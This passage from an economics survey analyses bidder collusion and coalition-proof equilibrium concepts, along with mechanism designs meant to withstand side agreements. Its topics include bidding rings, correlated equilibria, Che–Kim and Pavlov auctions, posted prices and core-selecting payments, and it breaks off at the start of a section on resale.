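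If the auctioneer settled ties by lot, that lottery could replace the coin. Bidders 1 and 2 could both bid 4, for expected payoffs of 3 and 2. But bidder 1 could instead bid 10 and get the item for certain at a price of 4, so this plan isn't self-enforcing. In the model of *Bidding Rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992), a cartel whose members can't pay each other can do no better than have them submit identical bids. A cartel that can make payments and keep newcomers out in effect auctions the item again among its members.

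The bidders can replace the coin flip with a phone call in which each says "heads" or "tails" at the same moment. Bidder 1 wins if they match, and bidder 2 wins if they don't. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other can't change the odds. Moreno and Wooders argue that players who can talk can always coordinate in some such way, so the feasible agreements should include correlated strategies, in which actions depend on a shared random signal.

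The pair's plan leaves out bidder 3, but all three bidders could agree to replace it with a lottery that picks bidder 1 with probability 0.5, bidder 2 with 0.4 and bidder 3 with 0.1. The two losers bid 0, so the winner pays the seller nothing, and the bidders' expected gains are 5, 3.2 and 0.3 respectively. All three prefer this to the coin toss. Honest bidding still fails to be coalition-proof, because the self-enforcing condition applies only to further deviations by members of the pair.

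Players can use a shared signal to plan a joint deviation from a strong Nash equilibrium that one of them will then want to abandon. Bloch and Dutta (2006), in *Correlated Equilibria, Incomplete Information and Coalitional Deviations*, describe two players with different favourite actions who each benefit if the other chooses the same action as they do. In one version, each gets 1 if both stick to their favourites. If they choose the same action, the player who likes it gets 1.8 and the other gets 0.8. Sticking to favourites is a strong Nash equilibrium, but tossing a coin to decide whose favourite they both choose gives each 1.3 on average. However, the player who loses the toss could get 1 instead of 0.8 by ignoring the result, so the coin toss breaks the equilibrium only under the strong test. In the auction, the loser has no such incentive because the winner bids 100.

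### Coalition-proof correlated equilibrium

Moreno and Wooders revised the coalition-proof test to let players coordinate through a mediator. The players agree on a probability $\mu(a)$ for each combination $a$ of actions. The mediator draws a combination using these probabilities and privately tells each player only their own action, which they are free to ignore. The agreement is a correlated equilibrium if no single player can gain by ignoring their assigned action.

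A coalition $S$ deviates by giving its unopened envelopes to a mediator of its own, who reads them and sends the members new instructions. Write $b_S$ for the original instructions and $\eta(a_S \mid b_S)$ for the probability that the new mediator replaces them with $a_S$. Outsiders still follow their envelopes, so the deviation changes the agreement to

$$\tilde\mu(a) = \sum_{b_S} \mu(b_S, a_{-S})\,\eta(a_S \mid b_S).$$

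Self-enforcing deviations are defined recursively, as before. An agreement is a coalition-proof correlated equilibrium if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation of this form that raises every member's expected payoff.

Three-player matching pennies shows what this adds. Each player chooses heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two. The game has three Nash equilibria:

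- Players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails.
- Players 1 and 2 choose tails and player 3 chooses heads.
- Each player chooses at random, with equal odds.

None of them is coalition-proof. If players 1 and 2 both choose heads and player 3 chooses tails, players 1 and 2 can switch to tails together and each get 1, the most either can get, instead of −1. If everyone chooses at random, all three match a quarter of the time, so players 1 and 2 each expect −1/2. They can both choose heads instead and expect 0, and neither can then do better while player 3 still chooses at random.

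But suppose players 1 and 2 toss a coin that player 3 can't see and both play whatever it shows, while player 3 tosses a coin of his own. Everyone expects 0. If player 1 or 2 deviates alone, the two fail to match and he loses a penny for certain. Player 3 does equally well with heads and tails. Players 1 and 2 can't get more than 0 together while player 3 chooses at random, and player 3 has no reason to join either of them, because their interests are opposed to his. Moreno and Wooders prove that this is the game's only coalition-proof correlated equilibrium. (They also ran a laboratory experiment on it.)

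Allowing shared signals can also remove equilibria. Consider two firms and a market with room for one. If both enter, each loses 2. If one enters, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither enters, both get 0. When each enters with probability 1/2, both expect −1/2. This Nash equilibrium passes the ordinary coalition-proof test because no other Nash equilibrium is better for both firms. But if a coin decides which firm enters, each expects 0, and neither gains by disobeying it. So the ordinary test can be too strict or too lenient for players who can coordinate by talking.

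### Private information

So far bidders 1 and 2 have known each other's values. Suppose instead that bidder 1 doesn't know bidder 2's. The coin plan gives bidder 1 an expected 3.5 whatever bidder 2's value is, while honest bidding gives him 10 minus that value. He should therefore accept the coin only if bidder 2's value is above 6.5. If it is 4, bidder 1 would get 6 by bidding honestly, but bidder 2 would still gain 0.5 from the coin. Bidder 2 therefore has a reason to claim that his value is 8, so bidder 1 learns nothing from the claim.

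Robert Wilson's 1978 work on economies with private information covers the two extremes, in which the members of a group either share nothing and act only on what they all already know, or share everything. Bloch and Dutta, in the 2008 version of their paper, define a middle case for players who have received private instructions from a mediator. The members of a group may act on a claim about their instructions if it meets a condition called self-selection. Any member who could make the claim falsely without being detected must do at least as well by keeping to the original agreement. Agreeing to the deviation is then evidence that the claim is true. Bidder 2's claim to value the item at more than 6.5 fails this condition, because he would also want the coin plan if his value were 4.

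With money, a ring can get round the problem. Graham and Marshall, in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, describe a scheme run by an outside agent, the "ring center":

1. The center pays each member a fixed sum.
2. Each member secretly reports a value to the center.
3. The member with the highest report bids that amount in the real auction, and the others bid nothing.
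4. If he wins, he pays the seller the second-highest bid in the auction. He also pays the center the amount, if any, by which the second-highest report in the ring exceeds that price.

If bidders 1 and 2 form such a ring, bidder 1 pays 3 to the seller and 8 − 3 = 5 to the center. His total of 8 is what he would have paid without the ring, so he has no more reason to lie to the center than to the auctioneer in an ordinary second-price auction. The center chooses the fixed sums so that it breaks even on average. If it collected 5 on average, it could pay each of the two 2.5, raising their payoffs to 4.5 and 2.5. Graham and Marshall also found that each member's expected payoff rises with the size of the ring, so the best ring for its members includes every bidder.

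### Joint misreporting

A bid in a second-price auction is a report of the bidder's value. If bidder 2 bids 0 in return for a payment, he misreports his value, but bidder 1 can still report his truthfully. In some other games, a group gains only if one member misreports and another also changes his action.

To cover such cases, Moreno and Wooders extend their concept to players with private information. The players report this information to the mediator, who then recommends actions. A coalition's own mediator can send false reports and alter the recommendations. A coalition's deviation improves on an agreement if no member is worse off, whatever his private information, and each member is better off for some value of his private information. An agreement is a coalition-proof communication equilibrium if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that improves on it.

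Their example is a version of matching pennies in which player 1 makes no choice but privately learns whether his penny shows heads or tails, with equal odds. Under the proposed agreement, he reports the side to a mediator, who tells player 2 to match it and player 3 to choose the opposite. Players 1, 2 and 3 then get −1, −1 and 2. Player 1 can't gain by lying alone, since player 2 would follow the wrong instruction. Player 2 can't gain by disobeying alone, because player 3 has the opposite of player 1's penny. But if player 1 always lies and player 2 always does the opposite of what the mediator recommends, all three pennies match every time, and players 1 and 2 each get 1. Checking false reports and disobedience separately would miss this joint deviation.

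The agreement survives under the definition in Einy and Peleg's *Coalition-Proof Communication Equilibria* (1992), where groups can agree only after the mediator has given the members their instructions. By then player 1 has already told the mediator the truth. Moreno and Wooders find this definition short-sighted, because if player 1 expects to be able to talk to player 2 later, he should lie to the mediator and then tell player 2 what to do.

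A group can also mislead outsiders. In an ascending auction where the bidders' values are related, each bidder learns from the prices at which others drop out. *Bids as a Vehicle of (Mis)Information* shows that a ring can use its members' bids to mislead outsiders into bidding less aggressively. The strong and coalition-proof tests hold the outsiders' strategies fixed, but a fixed strategy may still depend on what the bidder sees.

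### The moment at which members agree

The coin plan in the auction works only if bidders 1 and 2 agree to it before the toss. If they first talk after seeing the result, one of them has no reason to agree. When the coin names bidder 1, the payoffs under the plan are 7 and 0, and bidder 2 gains nothing compared with honest bidding. When it names bidder 2, the payoffs are 0 and 5, and bidder 1 loses 2. Honest bidding therefore survives, unless the two can toss again. In *Coalition-proof correlated equilibrium*, Ray (1996) builds the signalling device into the game, so a deviating group can't replace it with a new one.

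Moreno and Wooders use the game of Chicken to compare their concept with Einy and Peleg's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **B** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A mediator who picks (T, L), (T, R) and (B, L) with probability 1/3 each gives both players an expected payoff of 5. If the mediator instead picks (T, L) with probability 1/2 and the other two with probability 1/4 each, both expect 5.25. Both agreements are correlated equilibria. Players who talk before they receive their recommendations will prefer the second agreement, so the first isn't coalition-proof in Moreno and Wooders' sense. Once the recommendations have arrived, a row player who is told to play B knows he will get 7, his highest payoff, and refuses any change. The first agreement is therefore coalition-proof in Einy and Peleg's sense.

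Talking late can also break agreements that survive early talks. Heller (2009), in *All-Stage Strong Correlated Equilibrium*, adapts an example from Bloch and Dutta.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 6, 6 | −2, 0 | 0, 7 |
| **M** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The mediator picks (T, L) half the time, and (M, L) and (M, C) a quarter of the time each, so each player's expected payoff is 4. No correlated equilibrium gives both players more, so the agreement survives if the players can talk only before they receive their recommendations. But a row player who is told to play M knows that both will get 2. He can tell the column player this and propose (B, R), which gives each of them 3. He has no reason to lie, because he would be getting 6 if he had been told to play T.

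The players couldn't have arranged this switch in advance, because the risk of a poor outcome keeps each player obedient in the good one. If they had agreed to replace (M, L) with (B, R), the column player would know on reading L that the row player was choosing T, and would play R to get 7. If they had replaced (M, C), the row player could safely play T on reading M.

Heller proved that this difficulty doesn't arise for the strong test. If an agreement resists every joint deviation planned before the signals arrive, it also resists those planned at any later stage, provided that the deviating members learn nothing about outsiders' actions beyond what their own instructions imply. If a group would want to deviate in some later situation, it could have planned in advance to deviate only in that situation, and that plan would raise every member's expected payoff. The argument assumes that members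 are bound by their deal, so it doesn't carry over to coalition-proofness.

In a game from Einy and Peleg with three players and two actions each, whether an agreement is coalition-proof depends on the definition. Moreno and Wooders show that every correlated equilibrium of this game leaves some pair with a self-enforcing improvement, so none is coalition-proof in their sense. Under Einy and Peleg's definition, one coalition-proof agreement has the mediator pick one of three outcomes with equal probability, worth (3, 2, 0), (2, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 2) to the players. They count a joint deviation only if it helps every member after every set of instructions. No pair has such a deviation, because one of its players sometimes already gets 3, the highest payoff. Bloch and Dutta also count a deviation that helps after only some instructions, so players 1 and 2 can break the same agreement. Einy and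 Peleg's condition seems too demanding for players who can wait for an instruction that suits them both.

### Who can talk to whom

An analyst can also limit the size of the groups. A profile is a $k$-strong equilibrium if no group of up to $k$ players can profitably deviate. With $k = 1$ this is Nash equilibrium, and with $k$ equal to the number of players it is strong Nash equilibrium. *Coalitional stochastic stability (2008)* points out that intermediate values of $k$ still don't guarantee that an equilibrium exists. In the auction, honest bidding is not a 2-strong equilibrium if the bidders can pay each other or toss a coin.

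Who is in a ring matters more than how many, since a ring gains nothing unless it includes the two bidders with the highest values. An auctioneer could therefore prevent a ring from gaining by keeping those two from talking, but he would need to know in advance who they are. Rules about what bidders can see may be more practical. Marshall and Marx show in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* that procedures for registering bidders and revealing information during the auction can block some kinds of collusion or accidentally make them easier.

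Lee, Abate and Wooldridge (2025), in *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions*, divide players into groups and allow agreements only within each group. Letting everyone talk can lead to deadlock when players disagree about which of several efficient outcomes to choose. Lee et al. found that in a class of congestion games, where players choose among resources that others may also be using, some divisions lead to the best outcome for the players as a whole. Grandjean, Mantovani and colleagues, in *Communication structure and coalition-proofness*, study a three-player game in which two players can gain by abandoning the equilibrium that is best for all three. Whether that equilibrium is coalition-proof depends on who talks with whom.

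The table applies these choices to honest bidding in the auction with values 10, 8 and 3.

| What the bidders can do | Does honest bidding survive? | When the assumption is apt |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on definite bids only | Yes | They can't pay each other or coordinate on a random signal |
| Pay each other | No: bidders 1 and 2 get 5 and 2 | They trust each other or have other business through which to pass money |
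| Use a shared coin | No: they expect 3.5 and 2.5 | They can talk before they bid |
| Use a coin, but without knowing each other's values | Only if bidder 1 thinks honest bidding will give him at least 3.5 on average | Nobody can verify a rival's value |
| Agree only after the coin has landed | Yes | They meet late and can't toss again |
| Talk only in groups that don't contain both bidders 1 and 2 | Yes | The seller can keep the strongest bidders apart |

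## Building a mechanism that survives side agreements

A designer who expects participants to form groups can try to choose rules that leave those groups nothing to gain. How well this works depends on the designer's goal, on what the members know about each other, and on whether they meet before or after they commit to taking part.

### Goals that groups can't overturn

A social choice rule lists the acceptable outcomes for every combination of preferences people might have. A mechanism implements the rule if its equilibrium outcomes are always exactly the acceptable ones. Maskin studied this problem using strong Nash equilibrium in *Implementation and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (1978).

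The test excludes some rules that seem undemanding. Suppose three voters choose among A, B and C, and the rule always accepts an option that at least two voters like best. Economists call this property "no veto power". It makes a rule easier to implement in ordinary Nash equilibrium but impossible to implement in strong Nash equilibrium.

Suppose voters 2 and 3 like C best and voter 1 likes it least. The rule accepts C, so the mechanism must have a strong Nash equilibrium that leads to C. Voter 1 would prefer any other outcome, so in this equilibrium he must be unable to change the result. Voters 2 and 3 can therefore force C. By the same argument, every pair of voters can force every option. Now suppose voter 1 ranks the options A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. If the outcome is A, voters 2 and 3 prefer C and can force it. If it is B, voters 1 and 3 can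 force A, and if it is C, voters 1 and 2 can force B. No outcome is stable, so no mechanism implements the rule.

Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory in the early 1980s. Their main tool, the effectivity function, records which sets of outcomes each coalition can force the result into. Dutta and Sen's *Implementation under strong equilibrium* later characterised, without effectivity functions, all the rules a designer can implement in strong Nash equilibrium.

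A mechanism can survive side agreements if it gives every participant a veto. Suppose each participant names an outcome, and the status quo stays in place unless they all name the same one. Any participant can then force the status quo, and all of them together can bring about any outcome. The strong Nash outcomes are therefore the ones that nobody likes less than the status quo and that no alternative improves on for everyone. If the three voters all rank the status quo last, then A, B and C all qualify, so the mechanism withstands group deviations but doesn't choose among the three.

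Bernheim and Whinston applied coalition-proof equilibrium to the implementation of social choice rules, among other problems. Fewer deviations count than under strong Nash equilibrium, so a designer can keep good outcomes stable more easily but has more trouble eliminating bad ones. Majority voting still fails in the example. Suppose an option needs two votes to win, and three different votes leave the status quo. If all three voters choose A, voters 2 and 3 can switch to C together. Voter 3 then has his favourite. Voter 2 can't do better by changing his vote again, because a vote for A restores A and a vote for B restores the status quo. The deal is therefore self-enforcing, and similar deals break B and C.

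### Side contracts under private information

In these voting games the participants know each other's preferences. When they don't, a group has to get its own members to tell the truth, and a designer can take advantage of this. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, developed the standard model, and Laffont and Martimort (1998), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, extended it to participants whose values are related. (The second paper appeared in a journal in 2000.) Their example in the later paper is a government that decides on the size of a public project and taxes two residents to help pay for it:

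1. Each resident learns how much he values the project.
2. The government proposes a mechanism. If either resident refuses it, there is no project and no tax.
3. A third party, who doesn't know the residents' values, proposes a side contract. It specifies what the residents will report to the government for each combination of true values, and what they will pay each other. These payments must add up to zero.
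4. Each resident accepts or refuses the side contract. If either refuses, they play the government's mechanism separately.
5. If both accept, they tell the third party their values. The third party then directs their reports to the government and enforces the payments.

The third party is fictional and represents whatever holds a real group together, such as years of repeated dealings. It aims to maximise the sum of the residents' payoffs. Laffont and Martimort included this third party partly because it gives an upper limit on what a group could achieve.

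The residents can lie to the third party, just as they can to the government, so the side contract must make honesty each resident's best choice. It must also give each resident at least what he expects to get by refusing it. In calculating that amount, the model assumes that his refusal does not change the other resident's beliefs about him.

A mechanism is collusion-proof in this sense if the third party cannot do better than proposing an empty side contract, with honest reports and no side payments. Laffont and Martimort prove that the government loses nothing by considering only mechanisms of this kind. If a mechanism and a side contract together produce some outcome, the government could write the side contract into its own rules and produce the outcome directly. The government might do better by also asking the residents about the side contract, but then the third party could coordinate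 those answers too, which leads to an infinite regress. Laffont and Martimort avoid this by letting the government ask only about values, a restriction that favours the colluders.

When the residents' values are independent, collusion does not hurt the government if it may treat the residents differently. When the values are correlated, collusion does hurt, because it prevents the government from using a bet that discourages lying. Suppose each of two residents has a high or low value. Both values are high with probability 0.4, both are low with probability 0.4, and each mixed case has probability 0.1. The government offers anyone who reports a low value a bet that pays him 1 if the other resident also reports a low value and costs him 4 if the other reports a high one. If his value is low, the other's is low with probability 0.8, so the bet is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. If his value is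 high, the other's is low with probability 0.2, so by lying he expects 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3 from the bet.

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that bets of this kind can leave participants with no gain from their private information, however slight the correlation. But two residents with high values can get around the bets by both reporting low values. Each then wins 1 from the bets and pays only the tax charged to a low-value resident.

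The best collusion-proof mechanism therefore limits the bets. When the correlation is weak, the government builds less than the efficient amount unless both residents report high values, and residents with high values keep some of their gain. As the correlation falls to zero, this result approaches the one for independent values. When the correlation is nearly perfect, the government can do almost as well as if the residents couldn't collude. It refuses to build when the reports differ, which sacrifices little because honest reports rarely differ.

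### Selling the whole problem to the group

Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, explain why collusion need not hurt the designer when values are independent, and their explanation applies far beyond the two-resident case. Suppose a buyer needs one of two suppliers to do a job. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the supplier knows it. If the suppliers compete, the buyer can do no better than a second-price auction, in which the lower bidder does the job and receives the higher bid, for an average price of 2/3. If they collude, the supplier with the higher cost bids 1, and the buyer pays 1.

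Che and Kim's alternative still gives the job to the lower bidder but changes the payments. The buyer pays a fixed 2/3 to the losing supplier, who then pays the winner the winning bid. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost θ bids 1/2 + θ/3. For example, suppliers with costs of 0.3 and 0.6 bid 0.6 and 0.7. The first does the job, receives 0.6 and gains 0.3. The second receives 0.667, pays 0.6 to the first and keeps 0.067.

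Whatever the suppliers agree on, the buyer pays them 2/3 in total and they bear the cost of the job. Their joint profit is therefore highest when the supplier with the lower cost does the job, and the auction already assigns it that way. The buyer could get the same result by paying a consortium of the two suppliers 2/3 to do the job.

The general construction starts with any mechanism that works when nobody colludes. Write $q(\theta)$ for the decision it makes after reports $\theta$, $v(q(\theta))$ for the decision's value to the designer, and $\rho$ for the designer's average payoff. Che and Kim replace the payments to the agents with new ones, $\hat t_i$, such that

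$$\sum_i \hat t_i(\theta) = v(q(\theta)) - \rho \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

while each agent's payment for any given report stays the same as before on average. Because the averages don't change, the agents have the same reasons as before to take part and tell the truth. The equation fixes the designer's payoff at $\rho$ whatever they report.

The group might still want to misreport when the designer's preferred decision is wasteful. Suppose a seller has one item, and two bidders' values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller's best auction without collusion has a reserve price (a minimum bid) of 1/2 and brings in 5/12 on average. It wastes the item by leaving it unsold when both values are below 1/2. A group that has already paid 5/12 would like to give the item to one of its members even then.

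The group can't afford to always give the item to the bidder with the higher value. The winner's value would average 2/3, which leaves 1/4 for the members to share after the seller gets 5/12. But they report their values truthfully under that allocation only if their gains average at least 1/3, the amount they would get from a second-price auction with no reserve. The group would be short by 1/12. Under the seller's allocation, the average value is 7/12, which leaves 1/6, exactly the amount needed for truthful reports.

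The result holds regardless of who organises the group, whose interests it serves, or whether members can pass the item on to each other. Che and Kim also extend it to correlated values when there are at least three agents and, if there are exactly three, at least one has more than two possible values. With two agents who each have two possible values, the designer has 8 payments to choose and 12 equations to satisfy. Adding a third agent with three possible values raises this to 36 payments and only 29 equations.

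Groups that include only some of the agents are harder to handle, because they can gain at the expense of the agents they leave out. If values are independent, Che and Kim's method still works as long as the designer can identify two members of any group that might form. Those two bear all the variation in what the designer pays the other agents. The others must have no reason to lie or drop out, even if they knew everyone's values.

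The construction has three limits. First, the agents must know the probability distribution of each other's values. Second, they must be willing to bear risk. If the two suppliers in the example have costs of 0.9 and 0.95, the winner is paid 0.8 for a job that costs 0.9, and the loser receives 0.667 and pays 0.8, so both lose money. Third, the agents must sign up before they can collude. Suppliers who compare costs first would refuse to take part whenever both costs are above 2/3, which happens one time in nine.

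### Groups that form before signing up

*Auction design in the presence of collusion* (Pavlov, 2008) compares three auctions for the seller with one item and two bidders. All three earn 5/12 if the bidders compete.

The first is the second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2. A group buys the item only if the higher of its members' values is above 1/2, pays the seller just 1/2, and gives the item to the member with that value.

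The second is Che and Kim's design, in which each bidder pays 5/24 in advance and the bidders then make all further payments to each other. If they can talk before they sign up, neither signs up when both values are below 5/12.

The third design is Pavlov's own. A bidder may stay out and pay nothing. A lone bidder gets the item and pays the seller 5/9. If both bid, the higher bidder gets the item and pays his bid to the lower one, who pays the seller 5/9. In equilibrium, bidders with values of at least 1/2 take part. A bidder who values the item at exactly 1/2 loses 1/18 if he is alone but gains 1/18 on average when he is outbid, so he is just willing to join.

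| Average revenue | Bidders compete | Group forms after signing up | Group forms before signing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Fees of 5/24 each, paid in advance | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.344 |
| Pavlov's auction with a price of 5/9 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.417 |

Advance fees are the worst of the three designs if the bidders can talk early enough. In Pavlov's auction, the group's best plan would be to buy only when the higher value is above 5/9. But if the group treats both bidders alike, a bidder with a value of 1 expects only about 0.36 from this plan and 0.375 from competing, so he vetoes it. This veto protects the seller, but only if the bidders don't know each other's values when they decide whether to join the group.

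Che and Kim independently reached many of the same results in *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (2007), which also covers groups that leave out some of the bidders. The seller can earn as much as without collusion if at least one bidder doesn't collude, if there are several rival groups, or if the best auction without collusion sometimes leaves the item unsold. The difficult case is when all the bidders collude in one group and the best auction without collusion always sells the item. If the seller then can't earn as much as without collusion, the best collusion-proof auction sometimes leaves the item unsold.

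### Groups whose members can't pay each other

Groups that can't use money have fewer options, but the designer also has fewer ways to exploit disagreements over money. Condorelli's *Weak Cartels at Standard Auctions* assumes that bidders with independent values from the same distribution can make binding agreements on how to bid but can't make side payments. No agreement improves on competition if and only if higher values are always less likely than lower ones.

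Whether bidders would accept a side agreement can depend on how their values are distributed. Suppose two bidders in an auction without a reserve consider tossing a coin and letting the winner have the item for nothing. If values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a bidder with value θ expects θ/2 from the coin toss and θ²/2 from competing. The coin toss is better for every value except 0 and 1, where the two are equal. But if high values are rare, a bidder with a high value usually wins anyway, at a low price. For example, if the probability density falls steadily from 2 at a value of 0 to 0 at a value of 1, a bidder with value 1 expects 2/3 from competing and only 1/2 from the coin toss, so he would refuse it and the agreement would fail.

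*Weak Cartels and Collusion-Proof Auctions* (Che, Condorelli and Kim, 2018) shows that the efficient auction and the revenue-maximising auction are collusion-proof only if every bidder's distribution has this declining shape. If all bidders have the same single-peaked distribution, the best collusion-proof method is a standard auction with a minimum bid. If nobody bids above the minimum, the seller negotiates with the bidders one at a time.

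All these models let groups enforce their agreements. *Collusion via information sharing* drops this assumption and recommends creating a conflict of interest inside the group, so that a member gains more by cheating than the group gains by colluding. This is close to the logic of coalition-proof equilibrium. The paper describes an auction that creates such a conflict and still earns the highest possible revenue when the bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution. A group that can enforce its agreements could still collude successfully in this auction.

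### Posted prices

A seller who doesn't want to model the group can post a fixed price. In the two-item example, if the price is 4 per item, bidder 1 buys the pair for 8, since it is worth 10 to him, and the others buy nothing. No group can change the price, and bidders 2 and 3 would lose money if they bought. The seller earns 8, whereas the Vickrey auction earns 6 when everyone bids honestly and 0 when bidders 2 and 3 collude.

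If there are enough items for everyone who wants one, a posted price is group strategy-proof (no group can gain by misreporting), even if the members can pay each other. This is because the group gains most when each member who values an item above the price buys one. Kudva and colleagues showed in 2025 that this protection fails if the seller has to ration items.

The seller also has to know enough to choose a good price. In the example, nobody buys at a price above 5 per item. At a price below 3, the three bidders ask for four items in total, and if bidder 2 or 3 gets one, the value of the sale is at most 6 instead of 10.

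With one item and two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best posted price is about 0.577, which earns 0.385 on average. This is about 8 percent less than the 0.417 a seller can earn when the bidders compete. If the bidders collude, a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5 becomes a posted price of 0.5 and earns only 0.375. A seller who expects all the bidders to collude but doesn't want to use Pavlov's more complicated rules should therefore raise the reserve from 0.5 to 0.577.

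Aggarwal, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Maximizing revenue in the presence of intermediaries*, designed a posted price for a seller who doesn't know which buyers are acting together. With $n$ buyers and $k$ identical items, the price is the average highest value among $n/k$ buyers, with $n/k$ rounded up to a whole number. For 20 buyers, 10 items and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is 2/3. If each group buys whenever that raises its members' total gain, the seller earns on average at least about 12 percent of the highest possible total value, however the buyers are grouped. This holds for a broad class of value distributions, including even spreads and bell curves. It is a worst-case guarantee, so actual revenue may be much higher. The seller needs to know only the number of buyers and roughly how their values are distributed.

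A posted price is less secure when the seller belongs to the colluding group. On a blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions, the protocol sets how users pay to have their transactions included, but the operator who assembles the next block can make private deals with them. Earlier researchers proved that the operator's revenue must be zero if such deals are never to help the operator and the users.

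Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, argue that this standard assumes too much trust between the colluders. Suppose the protocol sets a price of 10, and a user values inclusion at 5. The operator could take the 10 and secretly return 6. But then a user who values inclusion at 20 would pretend to value it at 5, and the operator would get 4 from him instead of 10. To prevent this, the operator has to return the same amount to everyone, which has the same effect as lowering the price. The operator will do so only if the lower price brings in more money.

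For a single user, the rules that survive are therefore posted prices that aren't too high. If the user's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the operator earns most at a price of 0.5. If the protocol sets a price of 0.8, both sides would prefer 0.5, but if it sets a price of 0.5 or less, no side agreement helps both.

Randomising the allocation is another defence. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies sales in which buyers pass invitations along a social network. None of the eight earlier mechanisms it compares is collusion-proof. The paper's own mechanism allocates the item by a lottery whose odds depend on the bids. In an example with four buyers in a chain, whose values are 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the winner's average value is 0.72, while several earlier mechanisms always give the item to the first buyer. The new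 mechanism can be made collusion-proof, but only with a weaker guarantee on the seller's revenue.

### Core-selecting payments

The Vickrey auction fails in the two-item example because the colluders pay so little that the seller would rather deal with bidder 1. A core-selecting auction rules this out. An outcome is in the core if, treating the bids as true values, no group consisting of the seller and some of the bidders could all do better by trading among themselves.

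When bidders 2 and 3 each bid 10 for one item and bidder 1 bids 10 for the pair, bidders 2 and 3 win and must together pay at least 10. If they paid less, the seller and bidder 1 could agree on a price between that payment and 10. Bidders 2 and 3 would therefore pay 10 for items worth a combined 6 to them, and would lose 4 from the scheme.

Karaca and colleagues extended the idea to procurement, including electricity markets. In their example of an 800-megawatt purchase, the VCG rule pays bidders 1 and 2 a total of 1,200 dollars when they collude and 700 when everyone bids honestly. Core payments can't exceed 600 dollars in either case, because bidder 3 has offered to supply all 800 megawatts for that price.

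The VCG rule is safe against such schemes if each additional unit costs a supplier at least as much as the last and the market's constraints have a suitable structure. But power stations have start-up costs, which violate the first condition, and transmission networks can violate the second. Karaca and colleagues prove that core payments are safe without either condition.

With this protection, honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 each really value one item at 8. They should win, and the Vickrey auction would charge them 2 each. A core-selecting auction charges them 10 in total, for example 5 each. If bidder 2 bids only 3, he still wins, pays at most 3 and leaves bidder 3 to pay at least 7. But if both bid 4, bidder 1 wins with his bid of 10, and the total value falls from 16 to 10. Some designers try to limit the problem by choosing the core payments that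 give bidders the least to gain from bidding below their true values. Britain and Switzerland have used variants of this approach to sell spectrum licences.

Core payments also depend on someone making a competing bid. If bidder 1 joins the group and bids 0 in return for a side payment, bidders 2 and 3 have no minimum to meet. Similarly, the core allows a price of 0 when two winners hide their interest in a second item. Core payments work well against losing bidders who inflate their bids, but do little against rivals who agree to bid less.

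### Asking bidders to name their partners

In 2012 Jing Chen and Silvio Micali proposed a version of the Vickrey auction in which each bidder reports both a value and the members of his group. If a bidder names someone who doesn't name him back, he pays a fine and nobody wins. Otherwise the item goes to the highest bidder, who pays the highest bid from outside his group. If bidders 1, 2 and 3 have values of 10, 8 and 3, bidders 1 and 2 would declare themselves a group, and bidder 1 would win at a price of 3.

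A ring of these two would also pay 3 in an ordinary second-price auction, so the seller earns no more from them. The advantage is that honesty is a dominant strategy for every group and every individual, and the item always goes to the bidder who values it most. Chen and Micali assume that group members know each other's values and care only about their total gain.

Aryal and Gabrielli (2015), in *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?*, estimated what this auction would have cost California, using highway contracts from 2002 to 2008. They flagged 15 of 413 bidders whose bids didn't look competitive, and a stricter test left 4. If the 4 formed one ring, the auction would have added about 34 million dollars, or 1.6 percent, to the state's spending. If all 15 did, it would have added about 107 million dollars, or 5 percent. Including the economic cost of the extra taxes raises the range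 to 2.08 to 6.5 percent. They argue that the state should compare these figures with its losses from collusion, which are unknown, rather than with the cost of fully competitive bidding.

The estimates assume that the new rules would not create new groups, which seems optimistic. Even if bidders 1 and 2 had never colluded, they would still cut the price from 8 to 3 by naming each other. They would not have to lie about their values or hide anything from the seller, and the state would have to promise never to use their declarations against them in court.

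## Checking a market in which buyers can resell

Most of the mechanisms so far end when the seller hands over the item. Buyers can often resell it, and Hafalir and Krishna (2008), in *Asymmetric Auctions with Resale*, think a seller probably cannot stop them. According to Garratt and Tröger (2003), in *Speculation in Second-Price Auctions with Resale*, several countries have tried to prevent resale of radio spectrum licences by attaching "use it or lose it" conditions. Buyers have reportedly got round these by setting up a shell company, buying a licence through it and selling the company. An analyst therefore has to treat later trades as part of the game, which changes even the check on single bidders.

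### Losing can be worth something

Without resale, bidding one's value is a dominant strategy in a second-price or ascending auction, partly because a loser gets nothing. With resale, bidding one's value is no longer dominant, because a loser may be able to buy from the winner and the best bid therefore depends on what the rival will do. Suppose a bidder values an item at 10, and a rival will bid up to 9 but would resell for 6. The first bidder gains 1 if he stays in and wins at 9, but gains 4 if he drops out and buys from the rival later.

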